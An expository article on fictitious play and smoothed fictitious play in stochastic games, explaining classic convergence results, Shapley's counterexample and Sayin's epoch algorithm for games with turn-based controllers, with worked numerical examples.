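# Convergence of learning dynamics in stochastic games with zero-sum or identical-interest stage payoffs

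## Stochastic games, control of transitions, and fictitious play

A stochastic game is a model of repeated interaction in which, each round, players choose actions, receive payoffs, and move to a new situation with probabilities that depend on those actions. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Economists have used it to study competing firms, and computer scientists use it as the standard setting for several learning programs that share an environment.

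The early theorems about stochastic games concern equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, but they leave open how players would reach one. The usual reason for studying this, given by Sayin (2022) in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games*, is that equilibrium is a better prediction of behaviour if players who merely react to experience reach it. Whether they do depends on the payoffs, the learning rule and, in a game with several states, who controls the transitions between states.

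### The model

A discounted stochastic game has finitely many states and players, and each player has finitely many actions. In state s, all players choose actions simultaneously, forming an action profile a. Player i then receives a stage payoff r_i(s, a), and the game moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and actions, which is the Markov property, so many authors call these games "Markov games". Player i tries to maximise the expected sum of its discounted payoffs, where a payoff k rounds ahead is multiplied by γ_i^k and the discount factor γ_i satisfies 0 ≤ γ_i < 1.

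A game is zero-sum if the players' stage payoffs add to zero in every state, and identical-interest if all players always receive the same payoff. A general-sum game has no restriction on its payoffs.

Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, works through a small zero-sum example with two states and a discount factor of ½. In state 1 the players face this table, whose numbers are what the column player pays the row player:

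| State 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, stay in state 1 | 0, go to state 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, go to state 2 | 1, stay in state 1 |

In state 2 neither player has a choice, the payoff is 0, and the game stays there forever. So the row player wants the two choices to match, partly for the immediate payoff and partly to avoid state 2.

A strategy can depend on the whole history of play. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state, and assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, such as playing Top with probability 0.3 in state 1. A profile of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their expected discounted payoff by changing only their own strategy. When everyone else's strategy is stationary, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process, a one-person planning problem with fixed transition probabilities. Such a problem always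 has an optimal strategy that is stationary and picks one definite action per state. Baudin and Laraki (2022) point out in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics* that a stationary profile is therefore an equilibrium if no player gains by switching to a strategy of this kind.

### The Q-function and the stage game

A player deciding what to do in state s has to weigh the payoff now against the value of where the game goes next. The Q-function adds the two:

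Q_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + γ_i × Σ p(s′ | s, a) v_i(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and v_i(s′) is player i's expected discounted total payoff from s′ onward. For each state, the Q-function gives the payoff table of an ordinary one-round game, called the stage game of that state. In Raghavan's example, the value of state 2 is 0. If v is the row player's value in state 1, the row player's payoff in that state's stage game is 3 + ½v at Top-Left, 1 + ½v at Bottom-Right, and 0 in the other two cells.

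The difficulty is that v depends on how everyone will play later. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) solves this for zero-sum games by iteration, and Raghavan carries out the method for the example. It starts from the guess v = 0 and solves the resulting one-round game, whose value is ¾. Substituting ¾ for v and solving again gives 297/304, or about 0.977. The next pass gives about 1.043, and the sequence converges to (−4 + 2√13)/3, about 1.070. It must converge because changing the guess by d changes the value of the stage game by at most γd, so with γ = ½ each pass at least halves the error. In the stage game at the limit, the row player's optimal strategy is to play Top with probability 0.30, whereas a player who ignored the future would use 0.25.

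Shapley proved in this way that every two-player zero-sum stochastic game has a value and an equilibrium in stationary strategies. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, extended existence to any finite number of players with arbitrary payoffs and individual discount factors. He applied Shapley's contraction argument to one player at a time. When the other players' strategies are fixed, a player's best attainable values are the unique solution of a contracting equation. To make all players' strategies optimal at once, he needed Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a solution exists but gives no procedure for finding it. The solution may also not be unique. Baudin and Laraki add that a stochastic game typically also has many non-stationary equilibria. With a single state and patient enough players, history-dependent strategies can support any feasible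 payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure alone. Work on learning in these games mostly aims for stationary equilibria, which are the simplest.

### Who controls the next state

In Raghavan's example, whether the game continues depends on whether the players' choices match, so neither player controls it alone. If instead Left always kept the game in state 1 and Right always ended it, the column player alone would decide whether the game continues, although the payoffs would still depend on both players.

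That modified game is a single-controller game, in which the same player's action determines the transition probabilities in every state. Games with turn-based controllers are more general. Sayin's definition requires that for each state s there be one player, i_s, such that p(s′ | s, a) depends only on s and on that player's action. The controller may differ from state to state, and the other players still act and affect payoffs. In a turn-taking game such as chess, by contrast, only one player has a choice in each state, so that player determines both the payoff and the transition.

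| Kind of game | Who decides the odds of the next state | Who affects stage payoffs | Raghavan's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-controller | one player, the same in all states | everyone | single-controller |
| Turn-based controllers | one player per state, possibly a different one each time | everyone | switching control |
| Turn-taking | the player whose turn it is | that player only | perfect information |

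Both single-controller and turn-taking games are special cases of games with turn-based controllers. The terminology varies between fields, which can mislead readers. For example, the computer-science paper *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* uses both "turn-based" and "switching-control" for the games listed in the table as turn-taking.

The distinction matters because of the second term in the Q-function, the future part of each player's payoff. If one player controls the transition out of s, this term depends only on that player's action in the stage game at s. The convergence proof for turn-based controllers starts from this fact.

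Equilibria are also easier to compute when one player controls the transitions in each state. Every input to Raghavan's two-state example is rational, but the game's value contains √13, so no finite sequence of additions, multiplications and divisions can produce it from those inputs. His chapter lists classes of game in which at least one solution can be computed this way. The list includes single-controller and turn-taking games, both zero-sum and general-sum, but includes switching-control games only when they are zero-sum.

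### Fictitious play

When there is only one state, the players repeat the same game. For this setting, George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950. Each player tallies the opponent's past actions, treats the observed frequencies as the opponent's strategy, and plays a best response to it. This assumes that the opponent's strategy never changes, which is false because the opponent is also learning. Berger (2005) notes that Brown's original process differed from the modern one in the order in which players update their beliefs, a detail that simplifies some proofs.

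If x_k is a player's belief about an opponent after k rounds, and a_k is the opponent's latest action written as a vector with a 1 in the place of the chosen action, the update is

x_{k+1} = x_k + α_k (a_k − x_k), with α_k = 1/(k+1).

This is a running average. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose both players show heads in round 1 and an indifferent player repeats their last action.

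| Round | Row plays | Column plays | Row's heads and tails so far | Column's heads and tails so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | H | T | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | H | T | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | T | T | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| 5 | T | T | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |
| 6 | T | T | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| 7 | T | T | 3, 4 | 1, 6 |
| 8 | T | H | 3, 5 | 2, 6 |

After round 3, the row player believes that the column player shows heads with probability 1/3. The column player shows tails again in round 4, so the updated belief is 1/3 + ¼ × (0 − 1/3) = ¼, which matches the observed frequency of one head in four rounds.

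Play cycles through the four cells in runs of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 rounds and so on, with each run from the third onward two rounds longer than the last. The history grows much faster than the run length, so each run moves the averages less. The row player's share of heads peaks at 68 per cent after round 31, 60 per cent after round 91 and 57 per cent after round 183, approaching the equilibrium share of 50 per cent.

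The coins themselves never look random, however. A best response is nearly always one definite action, and it flips abruptly when a belief crosses a threshold. Smoothed fictitious play, which Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps introduced in 1993, replaces it with a randomised reply that favours better actions. In the commonest version, the logit rule, a player whose actions have expected payoffs u(a) chooses a with probability

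exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ exp(u(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all of the player's actions b and the number τ > 0 is the temperature. After round 3 of matching pennies, the row player expects −1/3 from heads and +1/3 from tails. At temperature 1 the rule picks tails with probability 0.66. At 0.1 the figure is 0.999, and at 10 it is 0.52, barely better than a coin toss. The same formula comes out of a different story, in which the player maximises expected payoff plus τ times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of the chosen distribution.

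A Nash distribution is a strategy profile in which each player's strategy is the smoothed best response to the others' strategies. It is only approximately a Nash equilibrium. In the one-round game obtained by setting v = 0 in Raghavan's example, with 3 and 1 on the diagonal, the row player chooses Top and the column player chooses Left with probability 0.25 each in equilibrium. In the Nash distribution under the logit rule, these probabilities are 0.51 and 0.26 at temperature 1, and 0.28 and 0.23 at temperature 0.1. As the temperature falls to zero, the amount any player could gain by deviating also falls to zero.

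### Where fictitious play converges

Brown conjectured that his procedure would solve any two-player zero-sum game, and Robinson (1951) proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. She tracked the average payoff the row player could have earned by best responding to the column player's whole history, and the average to which the column player could have held the row player by best responding to the row player's whole history. The value of the game lies between these two averages, and she showed that both converge to it. In matching pennies, the gap between them is 1.33 after 3 rounds, 0.39 after 31 and 0.15 after 183.

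Her proof works by induction on the size of the payoff table. If some row or column is never a best response during a long stretch of play, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the result already holds, so the accumulated distance grows only slightly. If every row and column is a best response at some point in the stretch, no option can have fallen far behind the others, so the distance is at most a multiple of the stretch's length, no matter how long the players had played before it. As the total number of rounds grows, both contributions vanish relative to it.

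*Fictitious play property for games with identical interests* (Monderer and Shapley, 1996) proves that beliefs in fictitious play approach equilibrium whenever the players share a payoff function, for any number of players. The result also covers every game that has the same best responses, to all mixed strategies, as a game with a common payoff. This includes potential games, in which one function gives each player's gain from any unilateral change of strategy, because each player's payoff differs from that function only by a term the player cannot influence.

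The proof shows that learning tends to increase the common payoff. In round k, each belief moves by roughly 1/k towards a best response. The expected common payoff, evaluated at the beliefs, rises by about 1/k times the players' gains from best responding, less an error of order 1/k² because the players all move at once. The errors have a finite sum and the payoff is bounded, so these gains must dwindle. The estimate of the increase relies on the common payoff being linear in each player's strategy separately. Baudin and Laraki stress that the total payoff of a game with many states is not linear in this way, even when the players have identical interests, so the proof does not carry over as it stands.

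Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved matching convergence results for the smoothed rule in zero-sum games, potential games, games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy (one that uses every action and that no small group of deviants can displace), and supermodular games, in which one player's move to a higher action makes higher actions more attractive to the others. Before their paper, no such results were known for the smoothed rule when a player had more than two strategies. They approximated the noisy process with a differential equation in which beliefs move continuously towards the smoothed best responses. For the first three classes, they found a quantity that changes in only one direction along the solutions of this equation, which rules out cycling. For supermodular games, they instead used the fact that higher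 beliefs lead to higher responses.

### Shapley's three-by-three game

Researchers once conjectured that fictitious play converges in every finite game, and Koichi Miyasawa proved in 1961 that it does when two players have two strategies each. It can fail to converge when each player has three strategies, as in the counterexample below from Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

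| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Shapley printed the column player's payoffs in a different order, but swapping the labels 2 and 3 for both players turns his version into this one. The row player wants to match the column player's number. The column player wants to be one ahead, with 1 counting as one ahead of 3. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each strategy with probability 1/3.

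Start both players at 1. The column player does better by moving to 2, the row player follows to 2, the column player moves on to 3, the row player follows, the column player returns to 1, and the row player comes after. Play never touches the three cells that pay nobody. Under the same tie rule as before, the tallies give:

| Rounds | Row, Column | Length of run | Row player's shares of 1, 2, 3 at the end |
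|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.00, 0, 0 |
| 2–3 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1.00, 0, 0 |
| 4–7 | 2, 2 | 4 | 0.43, 0.57, 0 |
| 8–14 | 2, 3 | 7 | 0.21, 0.79, 0 |
| 15–26 | 3, 3 | 12 | 0.12, 0.42, 0.46 |
| 27–45 | 3, 1 | 19 | 0.07, 0.24, 0.69 |
| 46–74 | 1, 1 | 29 | 0.43, 0.15, 0.42 |
| 75–118 | 1, 2 | 44 | 0.64, 0.09, 0.26 |
| 119–184 | 2, 2 | 66 | 0.41, 0.42, 0.17 |
| 185–282 | 2, 3 | 98 | 0.27, 0.62, 0.11 |

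In matching pennies, each run from the third onward was two rounds longer than the one before. Here the ratio of each run's length to the previous one's approaches θ ≈ 1.466, the real root of θ³ − θ² = 1. Shapley found that successive runs of (1, 1) grow by a factor approaching θ⁶, which is nearly 10.

The row player switches from 2 to 3 only when the column player's count of 3s has overtaken the count of 2s. That count has a lot of catching up to do, because the column player leaves 3 unused for four runs before returning to it. The catching up takes a fixed fraction of all the rounds played so far, close to a third, so each new run moves the averages about as far as the previous one did, and the beliefs circle the equilibrium without approaching it. In the long run, the most frequent strategy always accounts for between 41 and 59 per cent of the row player's past plays.

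Shapley proved this failure for a whole class of games with the same ordering of payoffs, under any tie-breaking rule and also with alternating moves. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, found that when both players begin from random mixed strategies, play in one representative game of the class reaches equilibrium about a third of the time. Despite the paper's title, random initialization therefore does not guarantee convergence. Hofbauer and Sandholm remark that the smoothed rule can also fail in Shapley's example.

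### What convergence amounts to

Smoothed fictitious play is random, so a player could, by chance, draw the inferior action every time. Theorems about it therefore establish almost sure convergence, meaning that the sequences of play that fail to converge have total probability zero. On almost every run, the process eventually stays within any given tolerance of its limit, but the number of rounds this takes varies from run to run, and the theorems don't bound it. Convergence can be very slow even without randomness. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, showed that in an n-by-n zero-sum game with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, unfavorable tie-breaking can keep the error from shrinking faster than t^(−1/n) after t rounds. At that rate, with n = 10, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as many rounds.

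Swenson, Kar and Xavier, in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, call convergence weak if only the time-averaged frequencies of play approach equilibrium, and strong if the strategies that players use from round to round do so. Robinson's theorem and that of Monderer and Shapley establish weak convergence. In matching pennies, for example, the averages tend to one half, but players repeat the same action for longer and longer stretches, which an observant opponent could exploit. Under the smoothed rule, strategies converge when beliefs do, because the response changes continuously with the belief. Swenson and colleagues instead get strong convergence by modifying ordinary fictitious play so that players best respond less and less often, and otherwise draw their actions at random from their own past frequencies.

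Neither sort of theorem is directly about the payoffs that players collect along the way. In a game where two players each get 1 if they choose the same of two options and 0 otherwise, they may start with different choices. Each then best responds to the other's first choice, so they swap and fail to match again. If each player breaks every tie by returning to their opening choice, they keep swapping forever. Their beliefs converge to ½ on each option, which is an equilibrium worth ½ a round to each player, but both earn nothing. Fudenberg and Kreps raised this objection, and *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* addresses it. The published version of that paper (1999) proves that players who remember the entire history almost surely coordinate.

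In Shapley's game, the players' beliefs never reach the equilibrium, but both players earn more than they would in it. Equilibrium play would earn each player 1/3 a round. Over the 282 rounds in the table, the row player averages 0.40 and the column player 0.60, because the cycle avoids the cells in which both get nothing.

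## The convergence theorem for games with turn-based controllers

Smoothed fictitious play converges in one-state games with zero-sum or identical-interest payoffs, where the players face the same payoff table in every round. With several states, the stage game at each state changes as the players learn, because its payoffs include the value of later play. A player who averages past observations at one state therefore mixes evidence from different stage games.

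Sayin found a way around this for games with turn-based controllers in which the stage payoffs at each state are either zero-sum or identical-interest. The players divide the infinite-horizon game into stretches of growing length and treat each stretch as a complete finite game. The payoffs in the last round of a stretch never change, so learning converges there first and then in earlier rounds, working backwards. Sayin presented the result at the 2022 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control and later corrected it; the account below follows the corrected version.

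### The epoch algorithm

The stretches are called epochs, and epoch t lasts t rounds. The players restart their calculations each epoch, but the game continues from the state that the last round of the previous epoch led to. Within an epoch, player i tries to maximize the discounted sum of that epoch's payoffs and ignores all later payoffs, so in the last round player i considers only the stage payoff.

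How a player should act depends on the state and on m, the number of rounds left in the epoch after the current one. The table shows m for the first five epochs.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Epoch 1** | 0 | | | | |
| **Epoch 2** | 1 | 0 | | | |
| **Epoch 3** | 2 | 1 | 0 | | |
| **Epoch 4** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| **Epoch 5** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

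Every value of m turns up once in each epoch long enough to contain it. Players pool what they learn across rounds with the same state and the same m, and keep it apart from everything else. For each pair (s, m), player i stores the following, where the raised m is a label and not a power:

- x_j^m(s), a belief about the strategy of each opponent j;
- Q_i^m(s, a), an estimated payoff for every action profile a;
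- v_i^m(s), an estimate of what the player can expect to earn from this point to the end of the epoch;
- c, a count of how often the pair has come up.

When the game is in state s with m rounds to come, player i goes through these steps:

1. Compute the smoothed best response B_i to the beliefs x_j^m(s), taking Q_i^m(s, ·) as the payoff table, and draw an action from it.
2. Observe each opponent's action a_j and set x_j^m(s) ← x_j^m(s) + α_c (a_j − x_j^m(s)).
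3. Set v_i^m(s) to the expected value of Q_i^m(s, a) when player i follows B_i and the opponents follow the updated beliefs.
4. If m is at least 1, set Q_i^m(s, a) ← Q_i^m(s, a) + β_c (r_i(s, a) + γ_i Σ p(s′ | s, a) v_i^{m−1}(s′) − Q_i^m(s, a)) for every action profile a. If m is 0, leave the table equal to the stage payoffs.
5. Add one to the count.

The second step is the belief update of ordinary fictitious play. The fourth step is a gradual version of Shapley's iteration, in which the player moves the table part of the way towards the stage payoff plus the discounted value of the next round. The player updates every entry, including those for actions that nobody took, which is possible because the algorithm assumes that players know their own payoffs and the transition probabilities.

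Each epoch starts with a value of m that the players have not met before. For this m, they begin with uniform beliefs and with Q_i^m(s, a) equal to the stage payoff r_i(s, a), which ignores future payoffs. Experience then builds up slowly. The first 1,413 epochs take 998,991 rounds, but in that time the players meet the last round of an epoch only 1,413 times, spread over all the states, and meet m = 1,000 only 413 times.

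Sayin compares the algorithm to a similar method that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002 for a single learner, and to that method's extension to two-player zero-sum stochastic games by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz. In Sayin's version, the players get repeated chances to correct their beliefs about the same finite game. Because the length grows, they eventually learn finite games of every length, whereas a fixed length would limit them to one.

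### What the theorem assumes

Each player must observe the current state and everyone's actions, remember these observations, and know its own payoff function and the transition probabilities. The players must also begin and end their epochs together. The dynamics are uncoupled because no step uses another player's payoffs or discount factor. The players do not need to know who controls the transitions at a given state, because the algorithm is the same in every stochastic game and only the proof depends on who controls them.

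Sayin assumes that the game can get from any state to any other through some sequence of action profiles. Smoothed best responses give every action positive probability, so play visits every state infinitely often. Other convergence theorems often assume infinitely many visits directly, which is harder to verify because it depends on how the players behave, while Sayin's condition can be checked from the transition probabilities alone.

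The proof also needs each state to come up infinitely often with each value of m. Sayin argues that this holds even if the game moves through its states in a fixed cycle, because each epoch is one round longer than the last, so the epochs and the cycle do not stay aligned. The argument works for a cycle of two states but fails for a cycle of three, A to B to C and back to A. The first six epochs are A, BC, ABC, ABCA, BCABC and ABCABC, so their last rounds fall on A, C, C, A, C and C. This pattern repeats, so no epoch ever ends at B. Beliefs about the last round at B therefore stay uniform forever, and the theorem as stated is false for them. The flaw does little harm, since the players never act on those beliefs, and the estimates they do act on never depend on them. It disappears if the cycle is not rigid, for example if the game sometimes stays in A for an extra round.

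The step sizes α_c and β_c must both shrink to zero while their sums diverge, and the sum of the squares of α_c must be finite. The choice 1/(c + 1) satisfies these conditions. Because the sums diverge, players can eventually recover from any bad start. The condition on the squares makes the randomness of the observed actions average out. Sayin does not impose it on β_c because step 4 uses known transition probabilities, with no random draw.

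The stage payoffs at each state must be either zero-sum or identical-interest. Sayin's definition of zero-sum allows any number of players, but the proof covers only two. With three players, smoothed best-response dynamics can fail to converge. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004) recall in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* that these dynamics cycle in a three-player version of matching pennies. A game with a zero-sum state must therefore have exactly two players, while a game whose states are all identical-interest can have any number.

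The temperature must be high enough that the Nash distributions of the identical-interest stage games are isolated from one another. For such games, Hofbauer and Sandholm prove only that beliefs approach a connected set of Nash distributions. To get convergence to a single one, they add the condition that each Nash distribution be hyperbolic, which means that, to a first approximation, small displacements from it grow or shrink exponentially in every direction. Without a single limit, the players' values could keep drifting, and the argument for earlier rounds requires those values to converge.

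In the state called C below, for example, both players receive 2 if they both choose their first action, 1 if they both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. Under the logit rule, this game has one Nash distribution at temperatures above about 0.32 and three isolated ones at lower temperatures. A low temperature is therefore not a problem in itself, but the proof has to exclude a continuum of Nash distributions and the borderline temperature at which two of them merge.

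Under these conditions, the theorem says that for every m, almost surely, the beliefs x_j^m(s) converge to a strategy profile π^m(s), and the estimates Q_i^m(s, a) converge to limits that satisfy

Q_i^0(s, a) = r_i(s, a),

Q_i^m(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + γ_i × Σ p(s′ | s, a) v_i^{m−1}(s′) for m ≥ 1.

Here v_i^{m−1}(s′) is player i's expected payoff in the limiting stage game at s′ when everyone plays π^{m−1}(s′). Each π^m(s) is a Nash distribution of the stage game with payoffs Q_i^m(s, ·), and together π^0 to π^m form a Nash distribution of the (m + 1)-round game. The limiting strategies depend on the number of rounds remaining as well as on the state, so they are not stationary. The theorem does not establish how well they perform in the infinite-horizon game.

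### The proof by backward induction

With m = 0, player i's payoff table is r_i(s, ·) in every epoch, so the players at s repeat the same one-round game regardless of play at other states. This game is zero-sum or identical-interest by assumption and is played infinitely often, so the one-state convergence theorem for smoothed fictitious play applies directly. The beliefs converge to a Nash distribution, and the values v_i^0(s) converge to the expected payoffs under it.

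Now suppose that the values with m − 1 rounds to come converge at every state. In step 4 of the algorithm, the player moves the table Q_i^m(s, ·) towards a target made of the stage payoff, which is constant, and the discounted value of the next round, which converges by assumption. Each visit multiplies the distance to a fixed target by 1 − β_c, and the product of these factors tends to zero because the β_c have an infinite sum. So the table converges, and the game the players face at s with m rounds to come approaches a fixed game.

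Approaching a fixed game is weaker than playing it, and here smoothing does some work. Because a smoothed best response, unlike an unsmoothed one, varies continuously with the payoffs, a small error in the table produces only a small error in the response, and both vanish together. Sayin's proof, like that of Hofbauer and Sandholm for one-state games, then studies the noisy process through a differential equation, a technique called stochastic approximation. For beliefs x_j in a fixed game, the equation is

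dx_j/dt = B_j(x_{−j}) − x_j,

where x_{−j} stands for the beliefs about everyone except j. If the payoffs change but converge, the limiting equation is the same. Hence, if smoothed fictitious play converges in the limiting game, it also converges along the sequence of games leading up to it.

It remains to show that the limiting game is one in which smoothed fictitious play converges, and this step uses the assumption of turn-based controllers. Once this is shown, the beliefs and values with m rounds left also converge, and the argument repeats for m + 1. For each pair (s, m), convergence fails with probability zero. There are only countably many pairs, so with probability one the players' beliefs converge at all of them.

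In this scheme, the values with no rounds remaining affect those with one, which affect those with two, and so on, with no influence in the other direction. Most proofs for stochastic games instead use a single value for each state, which both affects the players' strategies and depends on them. *Finite-horizon Approximations and Episodic Equilibrium for Stochastic Games* (Sayin, 2023) explains that these proofs break the circular dependence with two-timescale learning, in which players update values so slowly that the stage games look nearly fixed to the faster process that updates beliefs. The epoch algorithm does not use two timescales, so its assumptions place no condition on the size of β_c relative to α_c.

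### Rewriting the controller's term

Let player c be the controller at state s, and let a_c be c's action. The limiting stage game then has payoffs

Q_i^m(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + g_i(a_c), where g_i(a_c) = γ_i × Σ p(s′ | s, a_c) v_i^{m−1}(s′).

The stage payoffs r_i are zero-sum or identical-interest, but they generally lose that property when the terms g_i are added. The players expect different payoffs from the states that follow, so g_1 and g_2 need not sum to zero or be equal.

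Players other than the controller, however, cannot influence g_i. For such a player i, g_i adds the same amount to the payoff from every action, so replacing it with any other function of the controller's action changes player i's payoff but not its best responses, smoothed or not. The controller c does influence its own term through its choice of a_c, so replacing that term could change its best responses. The proof therefore leaves the controller's payoff unchanged and adjusts the other players' payoffs to match it.

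If the stage payoffs at s are zero-sum between c and an opponent d, let the controller receive r_c(s, a) + g_c(a_c), as before, and let the opponent receive r_d(s, a) − g_c(a_c). These payoffs add to zero. The opponent's true payoff is r_d(s, a) + g_d(a_c), which differs from the new one by g_c(a_c) + g_d(a_c). This difference depends only on the controller's action.

If the stage payoffs are identical-interest, with common payoff r(s, a), let every player receive r(s, a) + g_c(a_c). The players' payoffs are then still identical, and for every player j other than the controller, the new payoff differs from the true payoff by g_c(a_c) − g_j(a_c), which again depends only on the controller's action.

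In both cases, the true stage game is strategically equivalent to a game that the one-state theorem covers. Strategic equivalence in general also allows each player's payoffs to be multiplied by a positive constant. This affects Nash distributions because, as Hofbauer and Hopkins point out, it has the same effect as dividing the player's temperature by that constant. Sayin's rewriting uses no rescaling, so the original and rewritten games have the same Nash distributions at every temperature.

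If two players jointly controlled the transitions at s, each could influence both future terms, and no such adjustment would be possible.

We can check the rewriting against the proof of convergence for one-state zero-sum games. Let x and y be the row and column players' strategies, and let p and q be their smoothed best responses. Hofbauer and Hopkins measure how far each player is from responding optimally. The row player's gap is how much that player's smoothed payoff (expected payoff plus the temperature times the entropy term) would rise by switching from x to p. The column player's gap is defined the same way for a switch from y to q. Both gaps are non-negative, and both are zero only at a Nash distribution.

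As the players follow the differential equation, each player's movement towards the smoothed best response always narrows that player's own gap, while the opponent's movement may widen or narrow it. If A is the row player's payoff matrix, the column player's movement changes the row player's gap at the rate (p − x)·A(q − y). The same expression with the column player's matrix gives the rate at which the row player's movement changes the column player's gap. In a zero-sum game these two rates are negatives of each other, so they cancel in the sum of the gaps, which then falls to zero. Hofbauer and Hopkins also use the strict convexity of this sum to show that a zero-sum game has only one Nash distribution at each temperature.

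A term in the column player's payoff that depends only on the row player's action drops out of this calculation, because the entries of q − y sum to zero. This also shows why g_d does not prevent convergence. For identical interests, the corresponding argument is that the common payoff plus the players' entropy terms increases along every path that is not at rest.

Hofbauer and Sandholm reach the same conclusion in a slightly different way, in a remark about transformations of payoffs. They observe that a term depending only on a player's own action affects that player's choices in the same way as a change in the random disturbances to the payoffs. Their theorems hold for a wide family of disturbances, so the dynamics still converge when such a term is added. In a state with one controller, future payoffs therefore do not prevent convergence, because the other players cannot influence them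 and, for the controller, they are equivalent to a change in the disturbances. They also note that a term in a player's own action can move the equilibrium, whereas a term the player cannot influence does not.

Hofbauer and Hopkins also show that the zero-sum class cannot be enlarged much. Suppose a two-player game has an isolated equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. If the corresponding Nash distribution is stable at low temperatures for every admissible way of smoothing the best response, not just the logit rule, then the game must be zero-sum after rescaling payoffs and removing terms that a player cannot influence. A proof that covered games outside this class would therefore have to depend on the particular smoothing rule.

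### An example with two states

One example is a two-player game with two states, Z and C, and a discount factor of ½ for both players. At Z, the stage payoffs are those of matching pennies, which is zero-sum, and the row player controls the transition. Top keeps the game at Z and Bottom moves it to C.

| Stage payoffs at Z (row, column) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** (stay at Z) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
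| **Bottom** (go to C) | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

At C, both players receive 2 if they choose Top and Left, 1 if they choose Bottom and Right, and 0 otherwise. The game then returns to Z regardless of their actions. Let the temperature be close to zero, so that Nash distributions are close to Nash equilibria.

In the last round of an epoch, the players at Z play matching pennies. Their beliefs converge to one half on each action, and both expect 0. At C, they play a coordination game with three equilibria: Top and Left, Bottom and Right, and a mixture in which each player chooses the first action one third of the time and both expect ⅔. Hofbauer and Hopkins show that mixed equilibria of games like this are unstable under smoothed best-response dynamics, so the players end up near one of the other two, depending on chance events early in their play. Suppose they have settled on Top and Left, which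 is worth 2 to each.

One round earlier, a player at Z adds half the value of the next state. Top leads to Z, which is worth nothing. Bottom leads to C and is worth ½ × 2 = 1 to each player.

| Stage game at Z, one round before the end (row, column) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

The payoffs in the top row still add to zero, but those in the bottom row add to 2. The players now share an interest in reaching C. Subtracting 2 from the column player's payoffs in the bottom row makes them 0 and −2 and restores the zero-sum property.

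| Rewritten game at Z (row, column) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

In both tables, the column player prefers Right by a margin of 2 against Top and Left by the same margin against Bottom. Only the row player chooses the row.

In equilibrium, each player must make the other indifferent. If the row player plays Top with probability p, then in the true game the column player expects −p + 2(1 − p) from Left and p from Right, which are equal when p = ½. If the column player plays Left with probability q, the row player expects 2q − 1 from Top and 2(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q = ¾. Both players then expect ½. In the rewritten game, p and q are the same and the row player again expects ½, but the column player expects −½. The players never carry out this rewriting, which is only a device for the proof, and the column player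 passes the true value, ½, back to earlier rounds.

The equilibrium differs from that of plain matching pennies only in the column player's mixture. The chance to reach C gives the row player a reason to choose Bottom, and the column player offsets it by playing Left more often, which lowers the current-round payoff from Bottom. The row player still mixes evenly, since that mixture depends on the column player's preferences, which are unchanged. Under the logit rule at temperature 0.1, the row and column players' probabilities are 0.473 and 0.747 instead of ½ and ¾.

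The entries approach these payoffs gradually. For example, the row player's entry for Bottom and Left begins at the stage payoff of −1 and should end at 0. If the value of C had already settled at 2 and β_c were 1/(c + 2), the entry after successive visits would be −½, −⅓, −¼ and so on. The column player's entries move in the same way. During this time, the players choose their actions in games that are neither matching pennies nor the game in the table above, which the convergence argument allows.

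Repeating the calculation for earlier rounds, with the players always settling on Top and Left at C, gives the following limits.

| Rounds to come | Row plays Top at Z | Column plays Left at Z | Value of Z to each player | Value of C to each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.688 | 0.625 | 2.250 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.703 | 0.719 | 2.313 |
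| 4 | 0.500 | 0.699 | 0.758 | 2.359 |

The theorem covers each row of the table separately. In this example, the rows also approach a limit as the horizon grows, with the column player's probability of Left tending to 0.7 and the values of Z and C tending to 0.8 and 2.4.

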